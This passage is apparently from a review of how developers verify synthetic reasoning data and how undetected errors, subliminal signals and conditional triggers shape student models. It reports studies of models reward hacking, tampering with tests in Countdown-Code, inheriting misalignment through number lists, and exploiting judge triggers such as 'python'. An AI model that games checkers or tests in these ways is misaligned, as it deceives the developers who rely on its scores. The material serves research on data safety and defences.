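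*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids the translation by having the model build its solution from predefined operations, each with declared input and output types. A program can then check the types at every step without step labels. But a check on types alone would accept 9 × 3 = 21, because 21 is a number.

Judge models can check steps that have no formal version, but doing so takes a lot of compute. In Gupta and colleagues' main test on science questions, step-by-step checking used about 8.5 times as many output tokens as writing one solution. Of the 35% of attempts it approved, 87.6% had correct answers, compared with 56.3% of all attempts. Taking a vote among eight solutions, which used about as many output tokens as checking, gave 82.9% at the same coverage, and the sample was too small to show which method was more accurate. In a separate test, 52 of 88 completed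 problems never reached a judge because the pipeline couldn't put the solution into the required form.

### Training a step-level checker

Developers can also train a language model to score individual steps, which requires many steps labelled right or wrong. One common way to label a step is to have a model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This method still relies on the final answer, so a faulty step gets credit when the model reaches the right answer anyway.

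Kamoi and colleagues label steps with exact tools instead. In their method, FoVer, models write solutions in formal language, and the solver Z3 or the proof checker Isabelle labels every step. The dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. FoVer takes one model call per usable solution, while labelling by continuation typically takes eight calls per step.

After training on this data, two small models were better at finding mistakes in mathematics written in ordinary language. The chance of scoring a correct step above a wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for one model and from 76% to 86% for the other. The gains were smaller when the models picked the best of seven solutions to a problem, with accuracy rising from 53.0% to 54.7% for the first model and from 64.8% to 66.2% for the second.

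The labels cover only formal logic and grade-school mathematics, so any skill at judging other steps must come from generalisation. The training also made one checker too strict. That checker gave a low score to a step that harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

The trained checker is still a language model, and student models can exploit its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a student model trained against a step-level checker lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, so that part of the gain had come from wording.

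Mang and colleagues trained a judge to score the whole trace against a rubric written for the particular problem. They tested the method on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, giving the student 1,024 attempts at each. The student produced at least one correct, soundly reasoned solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% after training on final answers alone. Miracle steps fell by 71%. The method requires a rubric for every problem and a judge model that applies it correctly.

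### Having people label the steps

People can judge steps that no tool can formalise, but it takes them a long time. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, to label individual steps in model solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. At that rate, grading and reviewing 1,000 solutions would take more than 2,500 hours.

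Experts also disagree about reasoning steps and sometimes can't follow them. Kamoi and colleagues cite a project that discarded 30% of its labelled solutions because annotators disagreed. Mang and colleagues dropped four problems because their annotators found the mathematics too hard or weren't sure how to interpret the solution.

### Asking for a proof instead

A developer can make guessing less useful by asking for a justification as well as an answer. Ren and colleagues tried instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let models decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest version, the share of solutions flagged for shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The stricter instructions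 seem worthwhile for a teacher model, because a missing training pair usually does less harm than a bad one.

A full proof in words has no final answer that can be easily checked, so a person or a program has to grade the proof itself. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the automatic grader scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. The grader sometimes treated a fatal gap as a missing detail and gave partial credit to a proof whose whole method had failed.

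A formal proof in Lean avoids this problem, but it requires a faithful formal statement, which many questions about science or everyday situations don't have. The proof also doesn't show that a separate explanation in words is correct. Lean can verify a proof that Ana bought 2 notebooks while the trace beside it still says that 9 × 3 = 21. A student model trained on that trace would be learning from reasoning that Lean didn't check.

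## Can data with only correct answers teach bad behaviour?

Data with only correct answers can teach bad behaviour, at least in experiments. Student models trained on correct programs have learned to reward hack, others trained on real bird names have answered as if it were the nineteenth century, and others trained on plain lists of numbers have picked up a preference for owls. A reviewer can find an unsound reasoning step by reading the item that contains it, but a dataset can mislead a student even if every item is acceptable, because the student also learns from what the items have in common.

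### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers tried to make a model reward-hack by training it only on honest solutions. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with their tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case and deliberately returning the wrong output. The instructions encouraged the model to do this, and it did so 28% of the time.

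The researchers then drew ten responses per problem to find honest ones, and used a judge model to remove any special-casing that remained. Since the dataset had only 146 samples, one researcher also checked many of them by hand, searching the traces for words such as "incorrect" and "test". The researcher found and removed two or three cheating programs that the judge had missed. The remaining labels are probably close to perfect, though they depend partly on one person's reading.

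Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these samples with the original instructions in place made it cheat less. When the researchers removed the encouraging instructions from the same samples and fine-tuned on those, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning traces, which the student learns along with the programs. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, but a faulty test expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model that wrote the trace notes the error, considers adding a special case to pass the test, and then settles on the correct program. According to a judge model, half of the traces mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them and 20% note that one is wrong. The student's training prompts leave out the instructions that encouraged this reasoning, so it learns to reason this way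 unprompted. Fine-tuning on the programs without their traces would test this explanation.

The effect also depended on the student model. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had high rates before training. Examples that end honestly are presumably an improvement for a model that already cheats often. But every model cheated more after training without the instructions than after training with them.

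The researchers say that training on honest solutions without the instructions produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheating solutions only. A critic objected that the ordinary training kept the instructions, so it mainly taught the model to cheat when told to. The objection seems right, because the cheating solutions produced more cheating than the honest ones when the instructions were removed in both cases. It is still surprising that correct solutions made two of the models cheat more. The researchers confirmed this effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains reward hacking in today's leading models.

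### A little cheating that passes the tests

A dataset can also contain a few wrong items that its developers believe are right. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything.

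The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 traces, of which 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of those, or fewer than 190, had passed by tampering. Because these were false acceptances, anyone who trusted the test would have wrongly thought the dataset contained only correct answers.

After fine-tuning on this data, the students almost never cheated. They then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90% of responses at the peak during training, and in more than 96% in the final evaluation. Without the fine-tuning, neither model learned to cheat in the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B also copied the teacher's method of rewriting the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the target.

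Not every fine-tuned model clearly learned to exploit the test. Khalifa and colleagues write that all of them did within 100 steps, but their own results show Llama 3.1 8B near zero throughout. Gupta and Joshi count only two of the six models as clear cases.

The share of cheating traces seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated in less than 20% of responses after training on the original data. In another experiment, the same model was trained on only 2,000 traces, 100 of which (5%) contained cheating, and then cheated in about 80% of responses.

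The habit also spread to other tasks. Before any of this training, a judge model classed 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions to HumanEval problems as cheating. Afterwards, it classed 38% as cheating. Qwen2.5-7B could no longer rewrite the test and instead copied expected outputs into its programs.

Removing the cheating traces before fine-tuning prevented all this. Cheating stayed near zero during reinforcement learning, and the student solved more problems honestly than under any other remedy the researchers tried. The filter requires an exact check of each solution against the original problem, but each solution has to be checked only once. Such a filter would not have helped with the 146 honest programs, because they contained no wrong answers to remove.

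### Real bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds. The training answers were 208 American bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". Each is a harmless answer to a request for a bird species, and a checker with a list of historical names would approve it. But the fine-tuned model answered questions on other subjects as though it were living in the nineteenth century.

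The effect was much weaker in open models, but Clarke and colleagues found a way to strengthen it. They put the name Michael before every request whose answer was an old bird name. They then added requests from James and Alice, whose answers were also names from the same book, but ones that people still use. The table gives the share of answers to Michael's general questions that had a nineteenth-century flavour.

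| Student | 600 old names only | 600 old names and 20,000 current ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-4b | at most 10% | 77.3% |

For other names, the rate stayed low. So adding 20,000 perfectly ordinary answers made the student's behaviour much stranger, but only for Michael.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression:

persona = a × task + b × name

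Here "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a bird and 0 otherwise, and "name" is 1 if the prompt comes from Michael and 0 otherwise. In the old-name examples, both are always 1 and the persona is present, so training establishes only that a + b = 1. Training could tie the persona to the task, the name or both. If it ties the persona mostly to the task, nothing unusual happens when Michael asks about something other than birds. The current names add examples in which the task is 1, the name is 0 and the persona is absent. Now a must be 0, so b must be 1, and the name alone brings out the persona. This greatly simplifies how a language model works, but it fits the results.

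It is less clear why a few bird names should affect unrelated answers. One theory is that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write as the kind of speaker who would have given the training answers. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) mention this theory and two others, but say researchers have too few examples to test them. They therefore built a system that searches for datasets with unexpected effects, and it found 6,575 covering eight behaviours. The datasets had to read like ordinary training data, but their answers did not have to be correct.

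Ye and colleagues also cite the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on a dataset meant to teach business skills. After releasing the model, the company found that this data had made it more dishonest.

### Number lists that pass on a preference

A person shown several of the old bird names together might guess what they have in common, but nobody could find a pattern in the data that Cloud, Le and colleagues used in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only outputs that matched a strict numerical format. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the instruction, on these lists. Its preference for owls rose substantially, although the data never mentioned them. They call this subliminal learning.

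Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the *Nature* version of the research, reports that with GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

Worse traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, a model that gives harmful answers its developers would not want. Training a student on its number lists made the student misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

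In the experiment whose data most resembled ordinary synthetic pairs, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher model's reasoning traces for mathematical problems. They kept a trace only if its answer was correct and its reasoning showed no misalignment. A student model trained on these traces still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

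The effect seems to require a teacher and student that come from the same original model. GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. The failure with Qwen2.5 suggests that the preference was not in the meaning of the lists, since any competent student should have been able to learn it from that.

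*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that animal preferences transferred in eight further tasks, including lists of names and minerals, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. The strength of the transfer varied greatly. A preference for whales transferred through the summaries almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer through them at all.

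### How can numbers carry a preference?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed quantity that, when added to the activations, changes the model's behaviour in a particular direction. The researchers calculate the teacher's vector as:

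v = average of [h(instruction + prompt) − h(neutral instruction + prompt)]

Here h stands for the activations, and the average covers many prompts. Their account of the transfer has four steps:

1. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations by roughly v, whatever the teacher is writing.
2. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses.
3. The student started out with the same internal structure, so learning a similar shift helps it predict those numbers.
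4. The same shift makes the student favour owls when someone asks about animals.

The researchers tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the resulting data had almost no effect on students. When they added the vector without the instruction, students picked up the preference. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait, so the vector accounts for much of the student's behaviour but perhaps not all of it.

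This account also explains why students learn some preferences but not others. In a test of 16 animals with Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector directly had no effect for four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and students didn't learn a preference for those four from number lists either. Different model families represent the same idea in different ways, which would explain why number lists don't pass on preferences between families.

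The main limitation is that Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Developers who update all the weights may therefore be less exposed, but relying on this would be risky because Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves, or whether thousands of steps add up to a noticeable trait.

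### Why reading the items misses the pattern

Suppose a teacher model writes lists of ten numbers and normally chooses odd numbers half the time, but some trait raises this to 51%. An average list then contains 5.1 odd numbers instead of 5, which nobody could detect in a single list. But 10,000 lists would contain about 51,000 odd numbers instead of 50,000. Chance alone would typically move the total by only about 160, so counting the odd numbers would clearly reveal the difference.

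A symbolic tool that checks each list's format would accept all of them. A person who read all 10,000 would notice the pattern only if they thought to count the odd numbers and knew how many to expect. Real signals are probably spread over many small tendencies, so it is even harder to know what to count. Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden traits by reading many examples, prompting language models to classify them, and showing a model examples in its prompt, but none of these methods worked reliably.

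The old bird names are easier to notice, but only when enough of them appear together. They make up 2.9% of the mixture with 20,000 current names, so a reviewer who read 100 random items would see about three, and each would look like a slightly unusual answer.

Reading a whole dataset may not be enough either. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of their datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each dataset would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. These datasets came from a search that favoured effects other language models failed to predict, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict. Still, the result suggests that both a person and a language model should read the data.

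### Looking for the effect inside a model

Since small tendencies add up over a dataset, some methods measure the dataset as a whole. In one method that Egan and colleagues mention, researchers run every item through a model and average its internal activations. The peculiarities of individual items mostly cancel out, while a shift common to all of them remains, as the surplus of odd numbers did.

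An average has to be compared with something, such as data from a trusted teacher or the vector for a suspected trait. Blank and colleagues used a trait vector to study students trained on number lists. The student's average shift grew steadily more similar to the teacher's vector during training, while for students of a neutral teacher the similarity stayed around 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which trait to look for.

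*DataShield* (2026) describes a filter with a similar limitation. The filter targets seemingly harmless training data that makes a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. Before fine-tuning, it scores each item by how far the item shifts the model along an internal direction linked to compliance, so that developers can remove the worst ones. This can detect effects that are not visible in the text, but it covers only one known kind of damage and would not be expected to flag data that teaches a preference for owls.

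Egan and colleagues try to find a trait without knowing in advance what it is. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. Skills should change by different amounts from task to task, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change by about the same amount on every task.

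Suppose three datasets move the student by 1, 5 and 9 units in the direction of some skill, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in the direction of the trait. The skill has the larger average, 5 compared with 1. But dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait now stands out. STIFLE makes the same calculation over all the weights at once:

u = S⁻¹m, scaled to length 1

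Here m is the average weight change, S describes how the changes vary across the datasets, and u is the estimated direction of the trait.

In tests on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, STIFLE estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on a tenth task. In every task evaluated, some amount of removal eliminated the preference while the student still performed well on the task. Subtracting five to eight times the amount needed to cancel the direction made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. This damages the student but can reveal an unknown trait to the developer.

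STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The method also requires the trait to appear consistently. The bird-name experiment casts doubt on Egan and colleagues' argument that inconsistent traits are mostly harmless because students don't inherit them reliably. In that experiment, the student's odd behaviour was rare overall but very common for Michael. Egan and colleagues list such conditional traits as future work. They tested only low-rank training and one simple kind of trait.

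### Choosing the teacher and keeping records

Egan and colleagues say that all existing defences require knowing the trait. Using a teacher from a different model family doesn't require this, and it seems to stop most subliminal transfer, but the table shows that it wouldn't stop everything.

| Data | Source of the data | Did it affect students from other families? |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists (Cloud and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 nano | No, when tested on Qwen2.5 |
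| Traces with some cheating (Khalifa and colleagues) | o4-mini | Yes, some Qwen models |
| Old bird names (Clarke and colleagues) | A book | Yes, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Gemma |
| Ordinary-looking data (Ye and colleagues) | A search using Qwen3-1.7B | Yes, many of the datasets |

Changing the teacher helps when the signal is specific to one model, but not when a student from any family can learn the behaviour from the text. The new teacher must also have a different starting point from the student. A different name doesn't guarantee that, as the transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shows, so developers need to record each teacher's base model as well as its name.

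They also need to record the teacher's instructions. The 146 honest programs had different effects depending on whether the training prompts included the instructions that had encouraged cheating. Someone given only the version without those instructions could not have known from the prompts why so many traces discuss the tests.

A developer who has recorded the teacher's instructions can also estimate which traits they might transmit. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, calculated the shift that each of many instructions caused in a teacher, added it to an untrained student, and compared the result with what students learned from the teacher's data. Across 12 settings with Qwen2.5, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. Such estimates can help a developer decide which traits to test for, but they aren't accurate enough to rule one out.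 Records of instructions also don't help if the teacher acquired its trait in earlier training, as Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teacher may have.

Another option is to keep the instructions in the training data, which researchers call inoculation prompting. If the prompt asks for bad behaviour, the student should learn to behave badly only when asked. Clarke and colleagues tested this with examples of a model gaming the stated criteria for a task, each under a prompt that told it to do so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the same prompt, about the same as before training. When ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate didn't rise under the ordinary prompt, so inoculation had confined the bad behaviour without removing it. The student also showed some of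 this behaviour under a similar prompt it had never seen.

Another method, consensus decoding, works while a model generates its answers. Egan and colleagues describe it for cases where developers have several datasets for the same task and only a minority carry a hidden trait. It keeps the trait out of the output but doesn't stop a model from learning it from any one dataset. It would also be of little use if the same teacher model had generated all the datasets, because most of them could then carry the trait.

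### Training a trial student

The most direct check is to train a student model on the data and see how it behaves. Ye and colleagues did this on a large scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on datasets of about 150 pairs each, asked it questions unrelated to the data, and had a judge model score the answers. Many of the effects they found also appeared in larger models and other model families, so a trial on a small model can give a useful warning.

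Ye and colleagues' procedure may also produce some false alarms. They flagged a dataset if training on it raised the behaviour above the range expected for the untrained model. They later had a stronger judge rescore the same answers, which corrects the first judge's mistakes but not for a sample that shows unusually high levels of the behaviour by chance. Developers who test many datasets should therefore repeat any worrying result with new answers and, if possible, a new training run.

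A trial can also miss a real effect, for instance if the developer tests for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong found that data from a teacher that favoured emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Across 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. A trait picked at random from the 30 candidates in each comparison would lose to some other about 97% of the time, so the teacher's trait does affect the student. It often strengthens closely related traits as well, so a test needs to cover a range of related behaviours.

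Whether a test detects a trait also depends on how the questions are worded. When Egan and colleagues passed on animal preferences through reasoning traces, students showed little sign of them when asked the usual questions. The preferences became clearer when the questions also asked for step-by-step reasoning, as the training data had. A trait tied to a name like Michael would be even easier to miss, because the developer would have to include that name in the test to find it.

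A small trial student from another model family could fail to pick up a subliminal trait that the real student would. To test for such traits, the trial student should start from the same base model as the real one, which may make the trial much more expensive.

Testing a suspicious part of the data on its own can also be misleading. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a teacher told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training for longer on the original 5,000 didn't have this effect, so the contrast with the ordinary lists must have caused it. A trial therefore needs the same mixture of data as the real training run.

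A test may also need to include the same stages of training. Khalifa and colleagues' student models almost never cheated after fine-tuning and would have passed a test at that point. The cheating appeared only during the reinforcement learning that followed.

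## How much harm does an undetected error do?

A wrong item that the checker misses may do the student model almost no harm, or it may ruin the training run. The outcome depends on the kind of training and on whether the errors form a pattern that the student can learn. Developers can therefore use looser approval standards for some datasets than for others.

### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Developers normally discard reasoning traces that end in a wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a small model trains only on such traces. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions per problem, and a program sorted them by final answer or test results. The researchers then fine-tuned small models on the right solutions, on the wrong ones, or on solutions written by people. The table gives the share of test problems that one of these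 models, Gemma-2-2B, solved afterwards.

| Test | Human solutions | Teacher's wrong solutions | Teacher's right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | none available | 16% | 36% |

Training on the wrong solutions gave higher scores than training on the human ones on all three tests that had both. Chandra and colleagues think this is partly because model-written text is closer to what the student would write, which makes it easier to learn from. To test this, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions. With the paraphrases, Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH-500 rose from 17% to 20%, and the larger Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%, its best result with any of the datasets.

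That is a good reason to prefer model-written text, but it doesn't show that correctness is unimportant. A checker separates right solutions from wrong ones by the same teacher, and here the right ones did better on three of the four tests. The exception, GSM8K, used only 594 traces of each kind. The margin was largest on Countdown, where one wrong operation makes the result wrong.

Many of the wrong-answer traces also contained mostly sound work. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer traces from each of two teachers, Gemma and Qwen. Six of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and seven of Qwen's had only minor problems, while four of Gemma's right-answer traces and two of Qwen's were fundamentally flawed.

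To see what thoroughly bad reasoning does, the researchers had the teacher write traces with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with right-answer traces. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH-500 fell steadily:

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues describe the result at 25% as tolerance to moderate errors, because the student's score matches that from training on human solutions. But the score was more than a fifth lower than with the unspoiled data. If the loss is proportional at lower rates too, 2% of such traces would lower the score by about 0.4 percentage points, or two problems out of 500, which is too small a difference for a test of this size to detect.

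In a larger comparison, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematical problems, which gave 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. Student models trained only on the incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the mathematical accuracy of those trained on the correct ones, and their improvement over the untrained model was 94.7% as large.

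The results were similar outside mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 27.4% on three tests of general knowledge, science and programming before training, 37.3% after training on correct traces, and 38.9% after training on incorrect ones. The students also didn't simply memorise the wrong answers. The same model solved 13.1% of the training problems before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to those problems, and 36.4% after training on right solutions.

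Yu and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns how to organise a long solution, using knowledge it already has. Two other results fit this. Larger students improved about as much from training on problems they could already solve as from training on a random selection. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. Wrong traces can teach a model to finish with a readable answer just as well as right ones can.

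The two sets of traces don't cover exactly the same problems, because problems that the teacher always solves appear only in the correct set and problems that it never solves appear only in the incorrect set. The incorrect set therefore has a larger share of hard problems, which may have improved the results of training on it.

When good data is scarce, a strict filter can lower a model's accuracy. Trained on only 512 correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five mathematical tests. Adding five incorrect traces for every correct one raised this to 26.4%, though it also gave the model six times as much data. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

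### Easy questions and hard ones

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) split the comparison by difficulty in *Klear-Reasoner*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on subsets of OpenR1-Math-220k, which labels each response as correct or not, and tested it on AIME 2024.

| Training problems | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45.00% | 40.22% |
| Hard | 45.63% | 47.29% |
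| Both | 44.58% | 42.92% |

Su and colleagues suggest that errors on easy problems disrupt what the student already does well, while errors on hard problems encourage it to explore. The harm on easy problems is the larger effect, although it was under one point on AIME 2025 and on a programming test. The benefit on hard problems is doubtful. Filtering the hard problems lowered the score by 1.66 points, but filtering the combined data raised it by the same amount, and Su and colleagues treat that gain as statistically insignificant. It is safer to conclude that filtering hard problems made little difference.

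One team rated 88% of their full dataset as hard, so they kept all the responses, right or wrong, in a training set of 1.5 million samples. They filtered strictly for reinforcement learning, dropping programming problems with fewer than 16 tests and keeping a mathematical problem only if most of 16 attempts by a strong model matched its reference answer.

### What these scores don't measure

All three studies score the student on its final answers or on whether its programs pass tests. Chandra and colleagues say that checking the reasoning by hand wasn't practical, so a student could have learned bad steps without lowering its score.

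The errors were also varied. A teacher that fails a problem 16 times may make 16 different mistakes, which leaves the student no single wrong answer to learn. A teacher that misreads "further 20% discount" the same way every time would be more dangerous. The scores also don't measure whether a student repeats a false fact from its training data. The answer to any one question in a mathematical dataset hardly matters, because nobody wants the student to memorise it, but in a dataset about who owns which football club, the answer is what the student is supposed to learn.

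Some harm appears only in later training, as it did with the 1.2% of traces in *Countdown-Code* that contained cheating. Chandra and colleagues leave the effect of wrong traces on later reinforcement learning to future work.

### How random errors weaken reinforcement learning

A simple formula gives the effect of random errors in reinforcement learning. Let f be the false acceptance rate and g the false rejection rate:

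- A right response scores 1 unless the checker wrongly rejects it, so its average score is 1 − g.
- A wrong response scores 0 unless the checker wrongly accepts it, so its average score is f.

The gap between the two averages is what tells the student which responses are better. With a perfect checker it is 1. With an imperfect one it is:

J = 1 − f − g

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7, and the student is right half the time. Right responses score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the group's average is 0.45. Subtracting that average leaves +0.35 for right responses and −0.35 for wrong ones. A perfect checker would give +0.5 and −0.5. The imperfect checker's signal therefore has the same direction but is 0.7 times as strong.

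The same holds for any share p of right responses. The average score is f + Jp, and subtracting it leaves right responses with J(1 − p) and wrong ones with −Jp, both J times what a perfect checker would give. If J is 0, as it is for a checker that accepts 70% of everything, the student learns nothing. If J is negative, the student learns to give wrong answers.

Training usually also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which further changes the signal. This barely matters in the example, but if the student is right only 5% of the time and the groups are large, the signal falls to about 45% of what a perfect checker would give. On hard questions, false acceptances account for most of the variation in scores and obscure the few right answers.

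Cai and colleagues state that the formula assumes the error rates are the same for every question and response, and that nothing about a response except whether it is right affects the verdict. Real checkers break both assumptions, for example by rejecting particular formats.

Cai and colleagues show that developers who know the two rates can undo the distortion by replacing each score s with (s − f) / J. In the example, a score of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a score of 0 becomes about −0.14, so right responses again average 1 and wrong ones 0. Developers have to skip the usual group comparison when they use this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. The correction also magnifies chance variation when J is small. An alternative needs only the false rejection rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending a random sample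 of rejected responses to a small judge model. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real checkers, the gain over uncorrected training was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### The same number of errors, very different damage

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of checker errors. Their main conclusion was that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Four of the experiments they report show how much the harm can vary.

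| Error | Without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions | 75.85% | 72.02% |
| Ordinary false rejections by a rule-based checker | 54.46% | 51.82% |
| Every reference answer taken from the model's own mistakes | not given | 9.0 points lower |
| Wrong approval for responses containing the trigger "python" | 85.6% | 0.6% |

The experiments used different students and tests, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

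In the experiment with reversed rewards, right responses scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1 on 40% of the questions. J was therefore 0.2, and the formula predicts slow learning in the right direction. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500. When the rewards were reversed on half the questions, J was 0 and the student learned nothing.

Other students were less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. How errors are distributed also matters. In another experiment, reversing the rewards of whole groups of responses had little effect at rates up to 15%, while reversing 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

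### Errors that the student can trigger

The formula fails when the student can influence the checker's mistakes. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time and happens to use the word "python" in 1% of its responses, and the checker accepts everything containing that word but is otherwise perfect. The checker accepts only 1% of wrong responses, so J is 0.99, and it would look excellent in an audit before training.

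But responses with the word always score 1, while the others average 0.8, so each update makes the word slightly more common. Once every response contains it, the checker accepts everything and J is 0. All the scores are then equal, so they no longer favour right answers and can't train the student to stop using the word.

In the experiment with real training, the damage depended on how often the student used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward it brought. A different trigger, the opening word "Certainly", held accuracy at 64.3% without destroying it. The student didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

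Judge models have such triggers even when nobody plants them. One judge tended to approve phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94.26% of the student's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematical problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the pattern was established within about 170 steps.

Repairing the judge helps, but only against triggers that developers have found. In one study, fine-tuning the judge on discovered triggers prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets, but another search found new triggers that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Occasionally using a trusted checker also helps only partly. With a check every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a check every 2 steps, and even then the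 student kept producing the trigger.

Students can also learn to avoid false rejections. One student began answering in Chinese because the checker wrongly rejected answers in English. The student still had to get the answer right, so this does much less harm than a false acceptance that the student can trigger.

Some false acceptances do little harm because the student can't learn to exploit them. For a set of Python problems, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. Over 800 steps, the student didn't learn to write more of these wrong programs.

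### When the reference answer is a likely mistake

A wrong reference answer does more harm if the student is likely to give it. In the apple question, two of the student's four responses were 58, so a reference answer of 58 would reinforce the student's mistake. If the reference answer were a random number such as 7,913, all four responses would score 0 and the question would contribute nothing.

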